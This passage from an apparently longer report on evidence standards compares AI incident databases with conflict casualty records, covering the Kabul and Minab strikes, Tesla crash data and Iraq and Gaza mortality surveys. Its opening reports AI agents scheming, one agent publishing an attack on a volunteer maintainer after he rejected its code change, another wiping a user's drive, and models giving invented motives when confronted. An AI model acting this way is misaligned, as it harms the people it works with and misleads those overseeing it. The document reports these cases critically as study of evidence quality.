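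The trend is harder to dismiss. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. False alarms should grow roughly in line with the posts, so they can't easily explain the difference. The models may have become more inclined to scheme, but the researchers accept other possible explanations. Developers released several new agents during those months, and people may have used agents more or become better at documenting their failures.

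The reliability of a single post depends heavily on its format. A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's site, so the user cannot rewrite the text. The copy can still mislead if the user had asked the model to play a part, perhaps in settings that the link does not show. Shared links exist mainly for chatbots. When an agent deletes files on someone's computer, the evidence is usually a screenshot, which anyone can fake in minutes. To guard against fakes, the study told its model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible stories, but a plausible fake would still pass.

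Even a genuine screenshot may contain weak evidence. In several incidents the AI "admitted" a motive when the user confronted it, and one agent attributed its technical advice to a "control bias". Models often produce the explanation a user seems to want, so such a confession shows very little about why the system acted as it did. A log of the files the system deleted would be much better evidence.

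The incident that scored 8 is convincing because of evidence from outside the transcript. An AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, after the volunteer rejected its code change. The volunteer wrote a separate account, and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not call for any such attack.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The omissions seem to be mostly minor, because Atherton lists the matplotlib episode and several of the more damaging cases, including a Google agent that wiped a user's entire drive. The two sources can also differ on an incident's scale. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, which they link to an AI coding tool, but Atherton's entry describes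 a far smaller failure, limited to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in mainland China.

### Grading, answers and later acceptance

The AI records do less than Airwars to grade evidence, seek an answer from the responsible party and record later acceptance.

| Record | Grade for evidence | Answer from the responsible party | Later acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | Grades from "discounted" to "confirmed" | Refers incidents to the armed force | Changes the grade to "confirmed" |
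| AI Incident Database | Cautious wording, such as "allegedly" | Has invited companies to respond | Editors can attach it as a further report |
| OECD monitor | None; the OECD does not verify articles | Only what the news articles quote | May appear as a separate event |
| Transcript study | Score from 0 to 9 | No step for asking the developer | No step for recording it |

The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses in 2023. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found that 48 had at least one tagged response. The tags covered 163 news reports and other documents, but only five of these were public official responses from the developer or deployer, as the database's own definition requires. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that started posting racist messages within a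 day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

The other tagged reports mostly contained comments to journalists or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. The comments to journalists often shifted the blame. For example, when the publisher of Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, it said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

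These figures probably understate how often companies respond, because editors rely on what contributors send in and many of the incidents predate the tagging. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that a company stayed silent. Atherton and McGregor have since redefined a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including regulation and lawsuits. The new definition helps readers trace an incident's consequences, but it makes the company's own response harder to pick out.

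An auditor can use Airwars' records to calculate what share of incidents the US has accepted, but the tags in the AI Incident Database are too imprecise for the same calculation about an AI company.

A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), does grade its evidence. It contains 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It rates 457 as high-confidence and 30 as medium-confidence, and sets aside another 52 leads whose sources the compilers could not retrieve. It also separates the 184 records of actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. The grade depends largely on whether the compilers had the original source or only a second-hand report. A high grade does not mean that anyone had reproduced the failure or that the company had accepted it.

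### Why the counts are not rates

None of these records can show how often AI systems cause harm. A count of incidents may rise because the systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because people report more of what goes wrong. To separate these causes, an analyst must divide the count by a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or miles driven, and allow for changes in reporting.

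Percentages within a database also depend on what gets reported. Of the Agent Incident Registry's records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. The figure rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records, so it mostly reflects who publishes what. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall while the harm grows if journalists become more interested in something else.

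Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations in the US involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The first estimate is the denominator for the second, and their work shows how much having a denominator can change an assessment of harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
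| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by about 44% |

Harmful responses rose in total but fell per conversation. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, which on its own would suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, and a 32% probability that the data cannot support any classification.

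Even that may be too confident, because the estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI published the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal intent, and it graded its own models' responses in difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to every chatbot. They calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rate, so the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. If OpenAI graded the newer models too generously, the improvement could be smaller or might not exist, and the public databases would not reveal the error.

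## Reconstructing a single event from its traces

A database entry seldom settles a dispute over a single event. To settle it, investigators look for traces that the responsible party does not control and check each part of the official account against them.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard. US Central Command announced that it had stopped an imminent attack on the airport by the local branch of Islamic State. It said that it had no indications of civilian casualties, and that large secondary explosions showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosives. Three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous".

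A New York Times reporter reached the house the morning after the strike. The Times identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a California aid group, and retraced his movements on the day of the strike with the help of relatives and colleagues. US officials thought they had watched men load explosives into the car. Security camera footage from the aid group's office showed Ahmadi and a colleague filling containers with water that afternoon.

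To check whether there had been secondary explosions, weapons experts studied photographs and video of the courtyard for the paper. A car full of explosives should have brought down walls and stripped the plants, but the experts saw no sign of either and found only one dent in the entrance gate. The damage was consistent with one missile strike followed by a fire.

The Times published its findings on 10 September. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, accepted that the strike had killed ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and called it a mistake.

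The reporters had disproved the claim about the car without seeing the drone's footage, but they could not establish why the military had made the mistake, which required access to the video and the staff. An Air Force inspector who had that access reported in November that confirmation bias had played a part, and that a child was visible two minutes before the launch. Internal documents the Times later obtained through a lawsuit showed that analysts had suspected within minutes of the strike that civilians had died.

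### The written standard

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is the main written standard for this kind of work. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2020. It is guidance, so courts can accept or reject evidence regardless of whether it meets the standard.

The protocol covers an investigation from the first online search to the final analysis. An investigator who finds a relevant video should save the file itself, the page around it, the web address, and a note of who collected it and when. The investigator should also compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. From then on, a chain of custody records everyone who handles the material. These steps protect a file only after someone saves it, so they can't show whether the video was already fake.

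Verification must therefore cover the file's earlier history. Under the protocol, investigators should examine the source, the file's technical data and the content. In practice the content often matters most, because social media platforms usually remove the data that a phone records about where and when it filmed.

Stanford Law School's *Annex A. Confirmation Details for Multimedia Used in Case Files* (2025) shows how modest the individual steps can be. Investigators located one video from Iran by matching the sign above a school gate to a news agency's photograph. Another video first appeared online on 14 December 2022, and they knew separately that an incident had happened in that place the day before. They concluded only that these details "suggest" a date of 13 December.

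When no sign in a video identifies the location, investigators compare buildings, trees and walls with satellite images, a process called geolocation. If two objects line up in the frame, the camera must be somewhere on the straight line that runs through them on the map. A second pair gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross.

Someone who knows the place and date can then work out the time of day from the direction of a shadow, because the sun's position in the sky depends on all three. The answer is a range of times, since nobody can measure a shadow in a blurry video exactly.

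### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an air strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and the local prosecutor counted 156 (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

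*Two Waves of Bombing*, by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, is the most detailed public work on the videos. Bellingcat examined two clips released by Iran's foreign ministry and traced the first to an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres away. The clip shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, and the fourth hits the area around the school. Another damaged building stood about 100 metres from the school, and Bellingcat could not tell from the clip which of the two the missile had struck.

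The time of the strike is also less certain than many reports imply. The table combines Bellingcat's work with evidence from *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Evidence | When the strike on the school happened |
|---|---|
| Satellite image showing no damage | After about 10:30 |
| Provincial governor | 10:45 |
| Father who was waiting outside for two sons | After about 11:20 |
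| Shadows in the first clip | Between 10:30 and 11:30 |
| First social media reports, just after 11:30 | Probably shortly before 11:30 |

The shadows fit both the governor's time and the father's. The first online posts make the father's time more likely, because news of a bombed school would probably not take 45 minutes to appear. A government-linked media organisation was present at the father's interview, but no one had an obvious reason to misstate the time.

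The best-known footage does not show the missile that killed the children, so the evidence about the weapon has a gap. The short video, released in March, shows a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hitting the compound. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, and PolitiFact reports that Bellingcat had struggled to work out who was responsible until it saw this video. But the shadows in it point to a time between 13:30 and 14:30, well after the attack on the school.

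Iranian media also published pictures of missile fragments that they said came from the school. Bellingcat identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one of them to a Tomahawk contract. Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments were found.

The case against the US was still strong. Israel denied any role, and it would be a strange coincidence if someone else had bombed the school a few hours before American missiles hit the compound next door. The US military's own preliminary inquiry then removed most of the remaining doubt. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the inquiry had found the US responsible. Shalev writes that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

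Outsiders also showed that the US could have known the building was a school. Satellite images analysed by the Post show that a wall had separated it from the compound since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school also had a website.

### The official position on Minab

President Trump first suggested that Iran might have hit the school itself, and called the Tomahawk "very generic". By June he was saying "Mistakes are made", according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), a strongly partisan account. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) notes that the administration had still not directly accepted blame in July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart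 and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress pushed again that month for the findings to be published.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) defends the delay, arguing that an inquiry during active combat, into a building that Cooper said was on an active cruise missile base, was bound to take time. This was a fair point in the spring. It is much weaker if, as Bloomberg reported in October, the investigation had been nearly finished for months and officials planned to delay its release until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor set a date for doing so.

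The UN mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the US had committed a war crime. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, which was a serious handicap. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

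### Whether AI helped choose the school

The US military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven, a system that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Maven runs partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

Unnamed officials have given different answers. In March they told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who took the same view. In October people involved in the military's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final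 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts may all be true. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database still listed the school as part of the military compound. Maven could have passed on that old label, and people could have approved the target without checking the label. Even if a human made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, that person may have trusted the software too much. Maven may also have made no difference. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably on a target list already, after decades of planning for a war with Iran.

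The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. The military's imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019 as well. By then the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were visible from above, so the age of the imagery alone doesn't explain the mistake. A person or a program either didn't examine the imagery closely or relied on the label instead.

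Nobody outside the government could check any of the claims about AI, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program proposed the target. To test the claims, an investigator would need to know when the site entered the target list, whether Maven ranked it before a person nominated it, and what the reviewers saw on their screens and for how long. The answers, if anyone recorded them, are in classified systems. Even Claude's basic role is unclear. The Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 on the first day.

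### The Key Largo crash

The crash behind the Tesla lawsuit happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. A Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, turned on ran off the end of a road and hit a young couple standing beside their parked truck. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. The driver, George McGee, had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

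In this case, the useful evidence was in the car itself, in a record of what its cameras had detected, called the "collision snapshot". According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and received confirmation that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

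About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and central screen to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave the investigator some data and said it was corrupted. The technician later testified that they had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could have caused it to install updates and overwrite the snapshot.

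The plaintiffs tried for years to get the data from Tesla and failed, even with a court case under way. In 2024 they recovered the computer from the police. Tesla proposed powering it up to see what it held. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected and worked on a forensic copy. Within minutes, he found the snapshot's data and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the upload.

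Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. He said Tesla hadn't thought it had the data and had no reason to conceal something that helped its defence. This could be true, but it fits poorly with a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla later said it had held the data on its servers all along, so another copy may have survived. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it.

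The data established what the car had detected, but not who was to blame. The car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and planned a path straight through the truck. Smith argued that this proved McGee had time to brake. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury split the blame between McGee and Tesla, and Tesla owed $243 million.

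Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, calling the dispute over the data "irrelevant". Bloom refused in February 2026, leaving Tesla to pursue the appeal it had announced. Other families may not be able to recover data the same way. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and the method would fail on a car that crashed today.

### What to collect first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process model for AI incidents with four stages: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. When collecting evidence, investigators should start with whatever will disappear soonest, even if something more durable would be more informative. The table follows their order.

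| Evidence, fastest to disappear first | Condition for recovering it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the processor running the model | Someone set up recording before the incident |
| Full text the model was working from | The operator logged it |
| Messages in transit to and from outside tools | Someone was capturing the network traffic |
| Working memory of the surrounding software | Investigators copy it while it still exists |
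| Logs of requests and responses | Logging was on |
| Documents the model could look up | Investigators copy them before anyone edits them |
| An agent's saved memory and record of actions | The software keeps them |
| The model's weights | The developer cooperates |
| Training data and its history | The developer cooperates |

Most of the evidence in the early rows survives only if someone decided to keep it before anything went wrong. An investigator who arrives a day later cannot collect a log that nobody kept. An injured user can therefore lose the short-lived evidence and also never get access to the weights and training data, which are often the most useful for explaining a cause.

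In the invented case of the financial assistant that promoted a fraudulent product, each party should preserve different evidence. The firm that deployed it should copy the reference documents, logs and settings before they change. The developer should preserve the exact weights and fine-tuning data, along with their hashes. The regulator can save only transcripts, times and whatever version number the system reports, so it should immediately ask the other two for their records.

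With these records, the regulator can show a pattern of harm and the firm can partly reconstruct the cause, but only the developer can trace it to the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that a joint report state a separate level of confidence for each finding, so that the developer's strong finding about the data does not make the firm's weaker finding about its software seem more certain than it is.

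The developer's finding deserves some suspicion too, partly because a developer would often prefer to conclude that an attacker caused the harm. Methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to particular training examples are also approximate, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators, not proof, and insist that investigators also consider whether the system did harm while working exactly as built.

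### Forged and doctored evidence

AI-generated videos circulated widely during the Iran war. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), an NPR story, notes that such videos seldom show the details of a specific place unless it is a famous landmark. Many also get the physics of an explosion wrong. The Tomahawk video from Minab passed both tests, and even the sign at the clinic entrance matched what was already known about the compound.

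The physics test will probably get less useful as video generators improve. Matching the location should stay useful for longer, because a forger would have to reproduce every wall and tree visible from one spot, and the damage would have to agree with satellite images taken afterwards. Footage from a second camera makes forgery harder still. One of the impacts in the Iranian ministry's clips also appears, from another angle, in the video released weeks earlier.

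An edited video can still show real events. Bellingcat found out-of-order frames, pauses and added labels in one of the ministry's clips, but still matched the impacts to real buildings. The edits do raise the question of what the ministry cut. Bellingcat asked for a longer version but got no answer before it published.

A clearly labelled image can also mislead people if it is copied without its caption. EconoTimes illustrated its article on Minab with a picture of the ruined school that it labelled as AI-generated. Without that label, the picture could pass for a real photograph of the event. Searching for the earliest copy of an image often exposes such cases, and it also catches real photographs reused from older wars. Some image generators add a hidden watermark. Finding one is good evidence that an image is synthetic, but not finding one means little, because other generators add none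 and editing can damage a watermark.

A chat screenshot is much harder to check because it has no background to compare with the outside world. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot, so the image has no altered pixels for detection software to find. A forger may name a model that did not exist on the date shown or get the page layout wrong, but both mistakes can be avoided with care.

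The auditor therefore needs a second record. The simplest check is to watch the user reload the conversation from the company's server, which removes any changes made in the browser. An export of the user's account data can also help, but the auditor should watch the user download it because the user could edit the file afterwards. For an agent running on someone's own computer, the auditor can compare the conversation with the files the agent changed and with records held by any outside services it contacted. The company's logs would usually be the best evidence that a conversation took place, but the company may want to deny it.

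Running a prompt again may not reproduce the response in a genuine transcript, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that this randomness can provide "plausible deniability". Developers could remove much of the doubt by digitally signing every response together with the time, the model version and the instructions in force. A user could then prove, without the company's help, what the system had produced, because nobody could forge a valid signature without the company's secret key.

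## Estimates from samples and overlapping lists

Investigators can only reconstruct events that somebody has noticed, so a list of known events gives only a minimum count. The list also leaves out events that nobody has had time to write up. By October 2025, Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza but had published only a little over a thousand, according to its director's article for CIPS.

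Investigators can estimate what a list has missed in two main ways. They can study a sample of places or people closely and scale up the result, or they can compare several lists and use the overlap to estimate how many events they all missed.

### A ground survey of strike sites in Iraq

In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal sampled air strikes from the war against Islamic State. They chose a small town, a larger town and a Mosul neighbourhood in northern Iraq, and visited all 103 sites that had been hit from the air while Islamic State held the area. Because they started from strikes rather than reports of deaths, their sample included strikes that had killed nobody, so they could calculate a rate.

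They went from house to house, using satellite images from before and after the strikes to avoid missing any ruins. They left out damage from ground fighting and houses that residents had demolished in revenge. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of Islamic State fighters. They also checked every reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

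The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so the reporters gave the sites' coordinates to US Air Force analysts in Qatar, who compared them with the Coalition's strike log. The analysts called a site a "probable" Coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 metres.

| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged Coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
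| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | About 1 in 5 | 75 |

The Coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate on the ground was 31 times as high.

That ratio needs some care because the official rate covers the whole country, presumably including many strikes far from any home, while the sample comes from built-up areas, where a bomb is more likely to kill civilians. The sample is also small, at thirty strikes. If they had been chosen at random, the true rate could have been as low as 8%, which would still be about 12 times the official rate.

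Khan says in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the Coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, including the 21 in strikes that its own analysts thought it had probably carried out. This finding is stronger than the ratio and doesn't depend on it. The sample may also have missed deaths. It left out western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest, and the families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so nobody was there to report their dead children.

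The survey also tested the Coalition's log. An Air Force captain told the reporters that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. According to the log, the nearest strike to a water plant in Qaiyara was 600 metres away, but the Coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman explained a similar mismatch at the town's main bridge by saying the log included only one of several strikes within an hour. The Coalition often rejected allegations because it had no record of a strike at that time and place, so gaps in the log could lead it to label reports of real deaths "not credible".

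### Household surveys in Iraq

A household survey can find deaths that no reporter or hospital recorded. Interviewers choose households at random, ask who lived there on a certain date, and record what has happened to each person since. If the sample represents the population, the share who died in the sample is an estimate of the share who died in the whole country.

The best-known dispute over this method concerns a survey of Iraq that the medical journal The Lancet published in October 2006. A team led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University surveyed 1,849 households and estimated that the war had caused about 655,000 deaths, some 601,000 of them violent. Iraq Body Count had recorded fewer than 50,000 civilian deaths at the time. A wide gap was to be expected, because Iraq Body Count's figure was a minimum and the survey's estimate included fighters. But in 2008 the Iraq Family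 Health Survey, which covered more than 9,000 households, estimated 151,000 violent deaths over almost the same period, about a quarter of Burnham's figure for violent deaths.

Critics argued that Burnham's interviewers had worked too close to main streets, where bombs were more common. The team rejected this, but outsiders could not settle the matter because the team gave a limited dataset to some researchers and refused it to others. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for pollsters, found that Burnham had broken its code of ethics by refusing to disclose basic facts about how the team had carried out the survey. Readers therefore had to take a very high estimate on trust, although the refusal does not prove that the estimate was wrong, and the team had good reason to protect the people it interviewed.

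Open data can reveal how fragile an estimate is. A later survey, *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, found 72 deaths from war-related violence in about 2,000 households. Michael Spagat, an economist and critic of Burnham's survey, rates this later survey by far the best of the Iraq surveys for data openness. In *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, he makes three estimates of violent deaths up to June 2011 from its data.

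| Deaths included | Central estimate | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| All violent deaths reported within households | 200,000 | 140,000–270,000 |
| Only those with a death certificate | 140,000 | 100,000–180,000 |
| Violent deaths of siblings | 140,000 | 110,000–180,000 |

The choice of question and the standard of proof changed the central estimate by 60,000 deaths. In the highest estimate, each death a household reported represents almost 2,800 deaths nationwide, so a few mistaken or invented reports would change the result substantially.

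### The Gaza Mortality Survey

Spagat later helped run a survey in Gaza, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research interviewed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Its teams could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, but most people from those areas had fled to places the teams could reach. The interviewers therefore looked in tent camps and shelters for households from particular pre-war districts.

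One adult in each household listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then said what had happened to each of them. Making the list first made it harder to add dead relatives from other households, who might then be counted twice. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. The researchers then adjusted the sample to match the population's age, sex, home district and household size.

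The survey's central estimate was 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The Gaza health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had reported about 49,090 for the same period, 35% below that estimate. The share of women, children and people over 64 among the dead was similar in both sources, at 54% in the ministry's figures and 56% in the survey. Neither source separates fighters from civilians, so neither total is a count of civilian deaths.

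One interviewing team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, which might suggest invented answers. The researchers found that the team had worked in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. Its interviews also looked the same whether or not a supervisor was present. Excluding the team's interviews reduced the estimate to 64,100, still far above the ministry's figure. The data and code are public, so anyone can repeat this check, whereas most of the people who doubted Burnham's survey could not run a similar one.

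The confidence interval measures only random sampling error, so the estimate could be off by more than the interval suggests. The survey could not interview families with no survivors. It treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive, although some were probably dead. If death rates were higher in the areas the teams couldn't enter, the total could rise by 7% to 27%. Respondents may also have reported too many deaths, but their households were on average smaller than those in earlier population data, which makes it less likely that they added extra people.

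The survey's estimate of non-violent deaths was also lower than some outsiders' figures. One projection put non-violent deaths from the war at four times the violent deaths, and a group of physicians claimed more than 62,000 deaths from starvation. Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths above the number expected in peacetime. Conditions worsened after January 2025, so the later figure is probably higher.

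### How overlapping lists give a total

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two or more lists to estimate how many events are missing from all of them. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that an unknown number of people, N, have died. One list names n1 of them, another names n2, and m names appear on both. If the lists are independent, the second list should include the same share of the first list's names as it does of all the dead:

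m / n1 = n2 / N

Rearranging this gives the formula:

N = n1 × n2 / m

If one list records 400 deaths, a second records 300, and 120 deaths appear on both, the second list contains 30% of the deaths on the first. It presumably contains 30% of all deaths too, so the total is 300 divided by 0.3, or 1,000. Together the lists name 580 different people (400 + 300 − 120), which leaves 420 on neither.

The formula works only if the overlap between the lists reliably indicates how much of the total they cover. Every row below uses the same list lengths and a true total of 1,000.

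| What happens | Names in common | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent and the matching is perfect | 120 | 1,000 | 420 |
| Both lists use some of the same sources | 150 | 800 | 250 |
| Researchers miss 20 matches because of different spellings | 100 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Each list mostly covers a different area | 80 | 1,500 | 880 |

Shared sources make the lists look more complete than they are. So does uneven recording, even when neither list copies from the other. A well-known doctor killed in a city may appear on both lists, while a labourer killed on a farm appears on neither. False entries make the lists look less complete, because an invented death lengthens one list and is unlikely to match anything on the other.

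### The Lancet study of Gaza

In January 2025 The Lancet published a capture-recapture study of Gaza led by Zeina Jamaluddine of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. It compared hospital morgue records, an online survey and social media obituaries. The study estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury up to 30 June 2024, against the ministry's count of 37,877, according to the school's summary, *Gaza*. The estimate was therefore 70% higher than the ministry's count. A Reuters story carried by Nukta wrongly reported it as 41% higher, which is how far the count fell below the estimate.

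Spagat and colleagues object that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the study was not fully independent of the count it was checking. It is hard to say which way this biased the result. Families who had already dealt with a hospital may have been more likely to fill in the online survey, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. But if families mostly used the survey to report relatives whom no hospital had recorded, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

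A third list helps with this problem because it lets researchers build models in which some pairs of lists depend on each other. But several models may fit the recorded deaths about equally well and still give different estimates of how many deaths are on no list, since nobody has data on those. In the Gaza study, the confidence intervals of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. According to the NZ Herald, Spagat told reporters at the time that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper conveyed, though he also called it good evidence that the ministry's count was too low. He seems right about the undercount, because even the bottom of that range is well above the ministry's 37,877.

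The later household survey made the study more credible. It used none of the three lists, covered six more months and found a similar shortfall, 35% compared with the study's 41%. The two methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to both be wrong by about the same amount.

### Checking an official list by name

Airwars tested the ministry's list more directly. The group named 2,993 people killed in almost 350 incidents during the first 17 days of the war, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war*. Its researchers took the names from social media and local reports and looked for them on the ministry's first published list, which covered 7,028 deaths. They found 74.7% of the names, The National (2024) reported.

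If the names Airwars collected were a fair sample of the dead, the ministry had listed about three-quarters of the dead within weeks, and the capture-recapture formula would put the total at about 9,400. This estimate is rough because the lists did not cover exactly the same days, and because people whose relatives mourned them online may also have been more likely to reach a hospital.

The match is good evidence that the ministry's list was fairly complete, but weaker evidence that every name on it was genuine, because more than two-thirds of the entries had no match in Airwars' data. This was mostly because Airwars had not tried to cover every death. The household survey is better evidence against padding, since a heavily padded list should exceed an independent estimate, and the ministry's total was well below the survey's.

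The ministry's record-keeping later got worse as the war damaged hospitals. Only 54% of the people in the Lancet study's social media data (1,721 of 3,190) were on the ministry's list, according to Airwars' *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*. Some of this drop may come from differences in how the two groups collected names. But Cyprus Mail's *How credible is the Gaza death toll* (2024) reported that Tripp, Airwars' director, also thought the ministry's accuracy had declined, although the "core gathering of names was still strong".

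Critics have found real problems in the ministry's figures. The ministry attributed 471 deaths to the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, while US intelligence put the toll at the low end of 100 to 300. The Jewish Chronicle reported a researcher's claim that five people on the March 2025 list had died in 2014, and that the ministry had removed nearly 2,000 names from earlier versions. Iraq Body Count, in *Gaza’s victim details and victim deniers*, replies that some people treat ordinary corrections to a public list as signs of fraud. The removed names equal about 4% of the ministry's toll in January 2025, which was some 26,000 below the survey's estimate. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

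Israeli officials spent years calling the ministry's figures unreliable. In January 2026 Israeli media quoted unnamed senior military officials as saying that the army now accepted that about 70,000 Palestinians had been killed, Reuters (2026) reported. The ministry's toll was then a little over 71,000. The army was reportedly still working out how many of the dead it considered fighters. This is not the army's formal position, and a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*.

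ABC News' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026) reported that the ministry's count passed 74,000 in September 2026. The count leaves out missing people and deaths from war-related illness (Camino Gonzalez, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, 2026). If the survey and the Lancet study are right, Israeli officials who accept the ministry's count are accepting too low a figure.

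### Why overlapping AI incident lists mislead

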